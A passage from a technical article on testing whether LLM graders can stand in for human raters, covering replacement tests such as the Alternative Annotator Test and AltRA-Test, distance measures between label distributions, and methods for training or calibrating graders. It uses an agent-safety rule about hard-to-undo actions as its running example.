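| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On the whole dataset, the grader looks slightly better than a human rater. But when the human raters were unanimous, it gave a different answer about one time in nine, and about one time in five on SNLI. Its labels barely changed from run to run, with an alpha of 0.97 on the unanimous MNLI items, so most of its mistakes there were consistent and averaging more runs would not remove them. Elangovan and colleagues point out that agreement coefficients were designed for human raters, whose errors tend to be random, and aren't meant to detect systematic errors.

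The table uses the mismatched comparison described above, which explains much of the grader's lead on the divided items. Elangovan and colleagues also give raw percentages, in which the human figure is the share of labels that match the majority. By this measure, the grader leads by only one point on the most divided items (61% to 60%) and trails people on the whole dataset (82% to 88%). These percentages favour people somewhat, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. People also score perfectly on the unanimous items because those items were chosen for their agreement, and a sixth person would probably have missed some of them. The grader's errors on those items still deserve attention, since five people independently gave the same answer.

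Low human agreement can also make a grader that has learned nothing look acceptable. On the shared branch, a coin flip would match a rater more often than two raters match each other. Elangovan and colleagues showed the same effect with simulated data in which two people labelled each item and a third label was random. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, their agreement is zero, but any third label must match one of them. The random labels therefore seemed to compare well with people when many items were disputed, and looked weak only as the share of agreed items grew. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. A developer can then require near-perfect performance on clear violations without requiring it where people are split.

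Using several graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because graders can share errors. In the data from Mukherjee and colleagues, graders' scores for linguistic acceptability correlated with each other at 0.356, almost the same as people's scores did (0.357), but with people's scores at only 0.207. A developer who looked only at agreement within each group would think that the graders had reproduced the human standard. Averaging the five graders' scores narrowed the gap, but the average was still farther from the human reference (67.6°) than the held-out person was (64.4°), even though it should have had an advantage because it contains less random error than one person's ratings. On task quality, the average of only two graders was closer to the human reference than the held-out person was.

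## Testing whether a grader can replace one human rater

For most developers, the alternative to a grader is another human rater, who will also disagree with the rest of the panel. The useful test is therefore whether replacing one rater with the grader would make the panel worse. Under this approach, a grader is faithful if it is interchangeable with a typical rater or better than one.

One advantage of this test is that nobody has to choose a pass mark for agreement in advance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated the labelling for 14 published studies. In the seven studies where people agreed more, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with people. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A pass mark of 0.45 would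 have rejected every model in the second group, even though these models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a formal procedure. It needs a group of raters, preferably at least three, who have labelled many of the same items. For a yes/no clause, the steps are:

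1. Leave one rater out. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as that rater, and the share who gave the same label as the grader.
2. Compare the two shares. The higher one wins the item, and a tie counts for both sides.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the grader did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the grader. These are their advantage probabilities.
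4. Subtract a cost margin from the rater's advantage probability, because human labels are more expensive. Use a paired t-test to check whether the grader's probability is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat for every rater and correct for the number of tests.
6. Count the raters that the grader has beaten. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

The correction in the fifth step is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all declared wins at or below 5%. Calderon and colleagues chose it because it allows for tests that depend on each other. These tests do, because each rater's labels are also used to judge the other raters.

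Suppose three raters judge one action. The first two raters and the grader flag it, but the third rater doesn't. With the third rater left out, the grader matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the grader wins. With the first rater left out, the remaining two disagree, so the grader and the first rater each match one of them and tie. The same happens with the second rater left out.

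If the grader had sided with the lone dissenter, all three comparisons would have been ties. With three raters and a yes/no question, a grader can lose a comparison only on items where the raters are unanimous. A test with a small panel therefore shows whether the grader gets the clear cases right, but hardly penalises it for siding with the minority on disputed ones.

The comparison is a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the grader is worse than the rater by more than an agreed margin, so a grader can "beat" a rater while doing slightly worse. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. With a margin of 0.2, a grader that wins 5% of items against an expert and loses 20% can still beat that expert, given enough items.

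*From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of language models' internal activations, used the test on 29 items with three raters and reported that the model "significantly outperformed" each of them. A pass with a positive margin doesn't support that conclusion. The study also had slightly fewer than the 30 items that Calderon and colleagues require for a t-test.

The winning rate is too coarse for choosing between graders, since with three raters it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Calderon and colleagues instead compare graders by average advantage probability, the mean of a grader's advantage probabilities over all raters. It estimates how often the grader does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater.

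In the example with ten raters, grader A always gives the majority label. It ties with any rater who gave the same label and beats any rater who didn't. Ties count as wins, so its average advantage probability is 1. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, for categorical labels, a grader that always gives the majority label is optimal under their test. Grader C, which flags everything, still scores 0.66 because it also gets credit for ties.

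Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts. Success also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape, such as whether the lesion was asymmetrical.

The choice of margin had a large effect. With a margin above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 almost none did. The margin also affects whether grader C passes. Suppose the ten raters hold the four readings of "hard to undo" described earlier, and the agent repeats the five actions many times. With a margin of 0.25, grader C would beat seven of the ten raters and pass. That margin is above the rule of thumb's limit of 0.2, but Calderon and colleagues accept any margin a researcher can reasonably justify.

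Rare violations are a more serious problem for anyone testing a safety rule. Suppose three raters agree perfectly on 100 actions, five of which are violations, and a grader never flags anything. The grader ties with every rater on 95 actions and loses on five, a gap of 0.05. That is significantly smaller than the strictest recommended margin, 0.1, so the grader beats all three raters even though it catches no violations.

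Calderon and colleagues found a similar effect in SummEval, a set of ratings of machine-written summaries. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 was the only model to give it about as often, and its advantage probability on consistency was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models. But its scores across the whole dataset hardly correlated with people's (0.12). The proposed remedy is to give rare labels more weight, which a developer testing for rare violations should treat as essential.

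### The AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test doesn't work when each person labels only a few items, as crowd workers often do, or when a dataset doesn't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for these cases. It ignores the raters' identities and measures how a panel's alpha changes when the grader supplies one of the labels:

1. Draw a sample of items from the dataset with replacement, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
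2. For each sampled item, draw k human labels at random. The default is three.
3. Copy this panel and replace one randomly chosen human label with the grader's label.
4. Calculate alpha over all the items for the human panel (R_h) and for the mixed panel (R_m).
5. Take R_m − R_h and add a margin.
6. Repeat this a few hundred times. The grader passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

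The margin depends on how much the raters disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

The last term is the disagreement among the human raters, and c is the largest proportional increase in it that the evaluator will accept, with a default of 0.1, or 10%. The evaluator chooses c for a panel of size k_c. The ratio k_c / k then adjusts for the size of the panel, because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three.

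If human alpha is 0.45 and k and k_c are both 3, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.55 = 0.055, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.395 and the grader still passes. When raters agree perfectly, the margin is zero, so the grader that never flags anything would fail because missing the five violations lowers alpha.

Omar and colleagues used the simulations described earlier, in which every item has a true label, to set the default for c. With four possible labels and 200 items, graders that were more accurate than the raters passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate graders passed 88% of the time. Yes/no questions are harder, because two labels often match by chance. With 200 items, the more accurate graders passed only 82% of the time.

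They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't handle every kind of input, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asks for some reasoning before the label, the model passed in 71 pairs (35%). When each model used its best prompt for the dataset, the number rose to 95 (47%). Some of this increase may be luck, since every extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass the test on the same items.

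Whether a grader passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, where human alpha was 0.72, but none passed on judging how lonely a writer was, where human alpha was 0.90. On the loneliness task, replacing one human label with a model's lowered alpha to 0.61 at best with the default prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes with that prompt, the grader raised the panel's alpha.

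The photographs in CIFAR-10H have established labels, so Omar and colleagues could also check whether the graders that passed were accurate. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt they tried, nine were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence that the test works when each item has a correct label, but little evidence about whether it works for clauses that careful people read differently.

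Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items are often enough. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed to pass was 111. A developer with a yes/no clause should probably plan for more items, given the simulation results.

One reason for the earlier advice to require a human alpha of at least 0.2 is that the margin grows as human agreement falls. In simulations, a grader that assigned labels at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05.

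Omar and colleagues also ran both tests on the nine datasets where the Alternative Annotator Test could be used. The tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, the AltRA-Test accepted nine models and the older test accepted none. On one about the safety of chatbot conversations, the AltRA-Test accepted four and the older test accepted nine. These datasets have no gold labels, so nobody can say which test was right. A developer whose grader passes only one of the tests should be cautious about relying on the grader.

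### Should a grader be allowed to raise agreement?

Both tests accept a grader that makes the panel more consistent. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the grader to blend into a group of raters. Its Statistical Turing Test replaces all of one rater's labels with the grader's and recalculates alpha, repeating this for each rater. The grader passes only if the average alpha after replacement is within a margin of the original. This is an equivalence test, so it also rejects a grader that raises agreement too much. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two groups of people who labelled the same items.

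He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets. On film ratings, alpha was 0.199 both before and after replacement, and the model passed the equivalence test. On the truthfulness of political statements, alpha went from 0.098 to 0.100, and the model failed. He and colleagues connect the failure to the model's tendency to choose the middle category. But failing an equivalence test only means that the data couldn't rule out a difference larger than the margin, and the average difference here was tiny.

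The test may also have been unable to detect a bad grader on the political statements. The group had 43 raters, so replacing one changes alpha very little. Random labels lowered it only to 0.090, a drop well inside the average margin of 0.034, although they also narrowly failed the test. The calculation also treats each bootstrap sample (a random redraw of the items) as a separate observation, so an evaluator can make the result look more certain by drawing more samples from the same 100 items.

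Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence variant of the AltRA-Test that avoids this last problem by also failing a grader that raises alpha by more than the margin. This variant needs many more items. In simulations with a slightly wider margin (c = 0.125), graders exactly as accurate as the raters passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. A grader that fails also isn't necessarily worse than a person, because it may have failed for being more consistent.

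The table below uses the running example to show how the criteria differ. It assumes that the ten raters hold the four readings described earlier and that the five actions recur often enough to make sampling error negligible. It uses a cost margin of 0.1 for the Alternative Annotator Test and the margin of 0.055 for the other two tests. The human panel's alpha is 0.45. One new grader perfectly applies the narrowest reading, which two raters hold, and another perfectly applies the broadest, which three hold.

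| Grader | Average advantage probability | Raters beaten | Panel alpha with the grader | AltRA-Test | Equivalence variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, majority label | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | Pass | Fail |
| C, flags everything | 0.66 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 | Fail | Fail |
| Narrowest reading, flags only the backup | 0.72 | 2 of 10 | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| Broadest reading, flags all but the local draft | 0.86 | 7 of 10 | 0.44 | Pass | Pass |

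Grader A raises alpha by 0.12, more than twice the margin. That is useful if the developer needs one decision per action and trusts the majority. But if the developer wants to know how people would react to an agent that overwrites the shared branch, grader A leaves out the four raters in ten who would not object. The equivalence variant rejects grader A, but it accepts the grader with the broadest reading, which also leaves out the other seven raters' readings. Alpha measures how much a panel agrees, so a grader can leave alpha unchanged while representing only one of the panel's views.

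### Majority and minority readings

The grader with the narrowest reading of the clause fails in the table because few raters share that reading. It applies the reading without error, and the two raters who share it may have understood the clause correctly. A replacement test can't distinguish a careful minority from careless raters, because both lower the panel's agreement.

Omar and colleagues simulated ten raters in two groups, each with its own correct label for every item. The split ranged from nine and one to five and five. Graders that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when they made somewhat more errors than the raters. Graders that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the groups were very unequal, even when they made fewer errors than the raters. This gap in pass rates closed as the groups approached equal size. Omar and colleagues regard this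 as correct behaviour for a test of the signal that raters share.

Calderon and colleagues raise the same concern about hate speech, where the only person who recognises an offensive remark often belongs to an underrepresented group. A grader that never agreed with that person could still have a perfect average advantage probability.

Omar and colleagues suggest that developers who want to represent several perspectives run the AltRA-Test separately within each group of raters. They tried this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the whole pool of raters with their best prompts, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

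These failures are weak evidence of a real mismatch. All of them were narrow, and a model is more likely to fail at least once by chance in 13 tests than in one. Human alpha was also below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, so even the passes in those groups are hard to interpret. But the failures show that a model that passes on the whole pool can still fail within a group.

Testing by group also requires the evaluator to know which groups matter. People who read "hard to undo" narrowly may have nothing else in common. If so, dividing raters by age or gender would not reveal that reading. Omar and colleagues considered choosing panels with varied labels instead, but rejected this because variety alone doesn't separate a minority view from noise.

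All of these tests use only one label per item from the grader, so they can't distinguish grader A from grader B. Another test could compare the distribution of a grader's labels on each item with the distribution of human labels, but Omar and colleagues leave that for future work.

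## Matching the full distribution of human labels

Comparing distributions item by item does separate grader A from grader B. In the shared branch item, six of the ten raters flag the action. Grader B's score of 0.6 matches that split, while grader A's score of 1 implies that everyone would flag it. If the proportions of human labels are the target, a grader is faithful when it reproduces how a population divides on each item, so the correct score also reflects the four raters who don't object.

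*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that graders are unreliable because developers train them on single labels, which imposes one correct answer on tasks that are often subjective or ambiguous. It argues that a reliable grader has to model the full distribution of preferences in a target population.

### Getting a distribution from a grader

A grader normally outputs one verdict, so an evaluator needs some way to turn it into proportions. Reading the model's token probabilities takes the least computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it could write. If the verdict is a single token, the evaluator can take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them to sum to one. This takes one pass through the model but requires access to its probabilities. *Beyond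 Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used only the five most probable tokens because OpenAI's interface returned no more.

Another option is to run the grader many times with some randomness and count its verdicts. Seven flags in ten runs give a probability of 0.7. This works with any model, but it multiplies the compute needed, and ten runs are too few to distinguish 0.62 from 0.68.

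The evaluator can also ask the grader directly what percentage of raters would flag the action, and use the number it writes.

When the prompt asks whether an action breaks the clause, token probabilities and repeated runs measure how likely the model is to repeat its own verdict. A stated percentage instead predicts how other people would judge the action. A model could assign a token probability of 0.99 to the verdict that overwriting the branch breaks the clause, yet correctly predict that four people in ten would disagree. The 0.99 would then be a poor estimate of the share of people who would flag the action, which is 0.6.

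### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Once the grader has a distribution for each item, the evaluator needs a measure of how far it lies from the human one. For a yes/no clause, the simplest is the gap between the flag share and the grader's probability. Total variation extends this to any number of labels:

total variation = ½ × Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

Here P(k) is the share of raters who give label k, Q(k) is the grader's probability for that label, and the sum runs over all labels. Without the ½, the sum is the L1 or Manhattan distance, which for a yes/no clause is twice the gap between P(yes) and Q(yes). Squared error squares each gap, so one large gap increases the error more than several small gaps with the same total.

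Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions by their ratio:

KL divergence = Σ P(k) × ln(P(k) / Q(k))

If the grader gives zero probability to a label that some raters chose, the ratio is infinite and so is the divergence. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. On the client email, the divergence from the humans to grader A is infinite, because two raters didn't flag the email and A gives that label zero probability. The divergence from A to the humans is only 0.22.

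Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

Jensen–Shannon distance = √(½ × KL from P to M + ½ × KL from Q to M)

It is the same in both directions and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds 0.83.

The table gives the mean of each measure over the five actions in the example.

| Grader | Absolute gap | Squared error | KL divergence from humans | Jensen–Shannon distance |
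| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.18 | 0.058 | Infinite | 0.20 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.126 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Grader B comes first on every measure, but the order of A and C depends on the measure. KL divergence places grader C, which always gives the same answer, ahead of grader A, which always matches the majority. If grader A gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, its divergence would fall to 0.48. With 0.999 and 0.001, it would be 0.89. A confident grader's KL divergence therefore depends heavily on how close its smallest probabilities are to zero, which developers rarely care about.

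KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon distance also penalise the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Grader B is 0.1 too low on both the backup and the client email, but its KL divergence is four times as large on the backup. This extra weight may suit a safety rule, where any doubt about an obvious violation is a bad sign. A developer who mainly wants to know how people split on disputed actions would do better with the plain gap.

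None of these measures accounts for the order of labels. Suppose every rater gives an action a severity of 4 out of 5. A grader that always says 5 and a grader that always says 1 both have a total variation of 1, the maximum. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 for the first grader and 3 for the second. When neighbouring ratings are one point apart, it equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' cumulative shares (the share of labels at or below each point). The ranked probability score sums the squares of such gaps. Evaluators usually calculate it against each rater's label separately, then average over raters.

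A metric that uses the order of labels can score a compromise that nobody chose as well as a rating that someone did. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) includes an item from a paraphrase dataset in which raters judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?". On a scale from −5 to 5, the four raters gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. A grader that put all its probability on 0 would have a Wasserstein distance of 3.25 from this distribution. So would a grader that put everything on 4, which one rater chose. Their total variation distances differ slightly, at 1 and 0.75. Reporting both distances is worthwhile if the developer wants to detect that raters fall into two camps.

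### The amount of disagreement and its direction

Sometimes a developer only wants to know which items people will disagree about, for example to send them to a human. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, score models separately on predicting this. For a yes/no label with flag share p, the variance of the human labels is p × (1 − p), which is zero when raters are unanimous and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. Applying the same formula to the grader's probability gives a predicted variance. Variance correlation is the correlation between the predicted and human variances across items. Their other measure, distributional alignment, is the mean absolute gap defined above, so lower values are better.

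A grader can have a perfect variance correlation and still have a large average gap from the human flag rates. People flag the client email 80% of the time and the archived emails 30% of the time, which gives variances of 0.16 and 0.21. A grader that gave 0.2 and 0.7 would have the same variances, and so a variance correlation of 1, but it would be wrong about the majority on both actions, with an average gap of 0.5.

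Ni and colleagues also give an example in which the grader closer to the human shares is less useful for finding disputed items. The human shares on two items are 0.33 and 0.40. One grader predicts 0.40 and 0.33, and another predicts 0.15 and 0.40. The first has the smaller average gap (0.07 compared with 0.09), but it reverses which item is more disputed, while the second gets the order right.

In the running example, grader B's variance correlation is 0.99. It is undefined for graders A and C because each predicts the same variance for every action.

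### Which models predict disagreement

Ni and colleagues tested 60 combinations of model and prompt. They used models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and three kinds of reasoning, with or without five worked examples. The models either stated the label proportions directly or were sampled ten times. The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. Every prompt included the dataset's original rating guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree. From each dataset, they drew 1,000 random items and 200 disputed ones. On the disputed items, at least two raters dissented from the majority, and the minority made up between a third and half of the labels.

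Stated proportions came closer to the human distribution than sampling did in 98% of matched comparisons on disputed items and 92.5% on random ones. They also predicted variance better in 95% of comparisons. Predicting the majority label was the only task where sampling was usually better.

The comparison has limited scope because the two prompts asked different questions. The sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that predicted people perfectly would answer "yes" in all ten samples for the shared branch, giving a flag share of 1 instead of 0.6. The experiment shows that a developer shouldn't estimate proportions by repeatedly asking for the majority label. It provides little evidence about a prompt that asks the model to answer as one randomly chosen rater would.

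Ni and colleagues' main result concerns models trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. They compared models of this kind, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with models that share the same base but learned mainly from human preferences. On disputed items, the R1 models came closer to the human distribution in only 18% of matched comparisons. Results on random items were mixed, with the R1 models having the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons and the better variance correlation in 40%, though the 40% figure wasn't significant.

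Long reasoning alone doesn't explain the weakness on disputed items. When the prompts stated proportions without worked examples, the average gap over the five datasets was about 0.25 for the R1 models, 0.21 for ordinary models told to reason step by step, and 0.26 for ordinary models that answered immediately. Reasoning therefore helped the ordinary models, but the R1 models lost most of that benefit. Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer rarely changed the results significantly.

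Ni and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model's reasoning covered raters' different backgrounds. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer makes a model treat a disputed clause as if it also had one right answer. The result may not hold for newer graders, because these models date from early 2025 and the smaller ones were trained on R1's outputs rather than directly on checkable answers.

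A small gap on items chosen for their disagreement is also weak evidence that a grader understands the disagreement. The flag shares of the disputed items all lie between one third and two thirds, so a grader that answered 0.5 every time would never be off by more than 0.17. Every average gap that Ni and colleagues report for the prompted models on these items is larger than that. The same constant answer would be useless on the random items, where most people agree.

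Much smaller models trained on thousands of items with several human labels each often did better than the prompted ones. On random hate-speech items, the better of the two trained models had an average gap of 0.115, compared with 0.135 for the best prompted model. On chatbot preferences, however, neither trained model could predict which items people would disagree about. Their variance correlations were 0.003 and 0.020, compared with 0.23 for the best prompted model.

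### Training a grader on proportions

If human labels help this much, an obvious step is to train the grader itself on them. Chen and colleagues do this in the work mentioned above, which the NeurIPS conference published as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They read the grader's token probabilities and adjust the model's weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = α × KL divergence from the human distribution + (1 − α) × cross-entropy on the majority label

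The usual training loss is cross-entropy on the majority label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. It makes training more stable. Chen and colleagues got the best results with α around 0.8, which puts most of the weight on the distribution of human labels.

With only a few raters per item, the human proportions are rough estimates. For each item, Chen and colleagues therefore search a small region around those proportions for the distribution that would give the model the highest loss, and train on that distribution instead. This makes it harder for the model to fit random variation in a small panel's labels.

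They tested the method on two datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI), on ratings of summaries, and on MT-Bench's chatbot comparisons. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

| Dataset | KL, no training | KL, trained on majority label | KL, trained on distribution | Accuracy, no training | Accuracy, trained on majority label | Accuracy, trained on distribution |
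| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 83.5% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Summaries | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 22.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 62.0% | 63.0% | 63.6% |

Training on the distribution of human labels hardly changed accuracy, measured as agreement with the most common human label, while KL divergence fell by more than half on SNLI and MNLI. The gain on MT-Bench is harder to interpret because some pairs may have only one human label, in which case the distribution assigns that label a probability of 1.

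Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models naturally come closer to human label distributions, but their figures don't consistently support this. Before training, Llama 3.1 was the least accurate of their four models on SNLI (64.9%) but had the lowest KL divergence (0.90). GPT-4o was 85.5% accurate and had a divergence of 1.75. Since KL divergence heavily penalises near-zero probabilities, a less accurate model that spreads its probability around can score better than a more accurate one that is overconfident.

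Other work supports training on more than the majority label. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across several measures and found that training on either the proportions of labels or every rater's separate label often worked best. Explanations may help developers who can't afford many labels. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, language models approximated human label distributions significantly better after seeing a few expert labels with written reasons.

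### Correcting a grader without retraining it

A developer who doesn't want to retrain the grader, or has no access to its weights, can use a calibrator, which transforms the grader's output without changing the model. For instance, a calibrator could learn that when the grader gives a flag probability of 0.99, about 70% of people flag the action. In *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (2026), Steindl and colleagues proposed NAPHA, a method that uses a different correction depending on how uncertain the grader is. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, NAPHA sorts items into three groups by the entropy of the grader's distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the labels. Each group has its own small neural network, which learns to turn the grader's distribution into the human one.

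Human-Residual Steering, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, makes the correction inside the model. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The method changes the hidden state at one layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

1. Learn a small set of directions, usually eight, in which to shift the hidden state.
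2. For each item, use a simple linear formula to choose how far to shift along each direction. Its inputs are the original hidden state and the grader's original scores for each rating.
3. Run the remaining layers on the shifted state and read the new token probabilities.

Training adjusts only the directions and the linear formula. For ordered ratings it minimises the ranked probability score, and for unordered labels it minimises cross-entropy against the proportion of human raters who chose each label.

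Lyu and colleagues first checked how much a change at one layer could achieve. They calculated the best correction for each test item from that item's own human labels, which would be impossible in real use. Over 14 benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader, this correction reduced the mean Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.565 to 0.179. The table shows the results for methods that can be used in practice.

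| Method | What changes | Mean Jensen–Shannon distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 0.565 |
| NAPHA, given probabilities | Output | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, given log-probabilities | Output | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Output | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | One hidden state | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning after Chen and colleagues | Weights in every layer | 0.338 |

Steering beat every calibrator on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Fine-tuning did even better, but it trained about 10 million parameters, while steering trained at most 115,000.

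The NAPHA rows are not a fair test of the original method, which Steindl and colleagues designed for proportions that a grader states in words. Lyu and colleagues gave it token probabilities instead, and they had to choose some training settings themselves because no code was available.

Dirichlet calibration rescores each label using a weighted combination of the log-probabilities of all labels, plus a constant for that label. It achieves 88% of the improvement that steering does. Some of that probably comes from learning how raters usually answer. In one benchmark on the factual consistency of summaries, about 85% of human ratings are the top score, and Dirichlet calibration cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.209. Making the grader favour the top score on every summary would produce much of that reduction, similar to how grader C reproduces the average flag share.

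The ranking of methods also depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. When Lyu and colleagues used KL divergence, Dirichlet calibration did better than steering on 8 of the 14 benchmarks in a single run. A simple calibrator is a sensible first choice for a developer who can see only a grader's output. Steering requires access to the model's internals and human labels for the criterion being graded, and preliminary tests suggest that a correction learned on one benchmark transfers poorly to others.

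### The Learning With Disagreements shared task

Researchers also compare methods through an open competition, Learning With Disagreements. Leonardelli and colleagues organised its third edition in 2025, and 15 teams submitted predictions on four text datasets. Raters had scored sarcasm from 1 to 6, scored paraphrases from −5 to 5, labelled texts in nine languages as ironic or not, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

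Earlier editions scored predictions by cross-entropy against the human proportions. The organisers dropped it because previous work had found that it behaves in counterintuitive ways. For example, cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the human labels, so a perfect prediction doesn't score zero when people disagree. In the running example, grader B matches the human proportion exactly on the shared branch and has a cross-entropy of 0.67. On the backup, its prediction is 0.1 too low, but its cross-entropy is 0.11, which looks much better.

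The 2025 edition used Manhattan distance for irony and sentence inference, and Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales. A perfect match now scores zero on every dataset. The maximum Wasserstein distance still depends on the length of the scale, so results on different datasets aren't comparable.

The teams' results can be compared with two simple baselines. One made random predictions, and the other predicted the most common distribution in the training data for every item. On irony, the best Manhattan distance was 0.422, and the second baseline scored 0.518. Halving these figures gives average gaps of 0.21 and 0.26 in the share of raters who see irony. The gain is modest, but irony items have only about five raters each, so even a perfect model of the population would mispredict some of the observed shares. On sarcasm, the best Wasserstein distance was 0.746, compared with 1.170 for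 the baseline.

A second task asked teams to predict each rater's label, which covers information that proportions leave out. If the ten raters in the example hold the four readings of "hard to undo" described earlier, a grader could predict the exact share of raters who flag each item without showing that the three who flag the archived emails also flag everything else except the local draft. It also wouldn't show that one broad reading of the clause explains all of those three raters' labels.

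Individual raters' labels were hard to predict. The best system got 28.9% of the irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label. The three systems that ranked highest overall still calculated the proportion of each label by predicting every rater's label and then counting. The winning team gave its model examples of each rater's earlier labels and found that these helped far more than the rater's age, gender or other demographic details.

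Modeling individual raters isn't always necessary, since a team that used no information about raters tied for first place in predicting the label proportions for irony. Modeling individual raters also may not work for a grader that has to predict the reactions of new people, because every rater in the test data was also in the training data.

### Turning a distribution into a verdict

The earlier argument for gold labels is also an objection to matching the full distribution, because someone has to make a single decision and a distribution doesn't provide one.

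A developer can turn a distribution into a verdict by choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, grader B flags the same three actions as grader A. If the developer wants an agent to stop whenever at least a quarter of people would object, they can lower the threshold to 0.25, and grader B will flag the archived emails as well. Grader A can't support that rule at any threshold, because it gives 0 to both the archived emails, which three people in ten object to, and the local draft, which nobody objects to.

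There is also evidence that a grader's distribution can improve the single answer taken from it. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the mean of a grader's distribution consistently worked better than its most probable rating. Lyu and colleagues compared the mean of the grader's distribution with the mean human rating on 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings. Steering raised the average rank correlation between the two means from 0.449 to 0.579, even though they had trained the steering only to match distributions.

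But a grader can be close to the flag share and still get the majority verdict wrong. A grader that gave the shared branch 0.49 would be only 0.11 from the flag share but on the wrong side of 0.5, while Grader A is 0.40 away and on the right side. Ni and colleagues found a similar conflict. Sampling matched the human proportions less closely than stated percentages did, but it predicted the majority label better. A developer who needs only the majority verdict should therefore test how often the grader gets it right.

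The developer also has to choose what share of people must object before an agent stops to ask, such as a quarter or half. Flag shares don't determine this threshold, since it depends on how much harm a wrong action would cause and how annoying it is to be asked. A threshold of 0.25 works as intended only if about a quarter of people object to the actions that the grader scores at 0.25, a property called calibration.

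## Calibrating a grader to the share of people who flag an action

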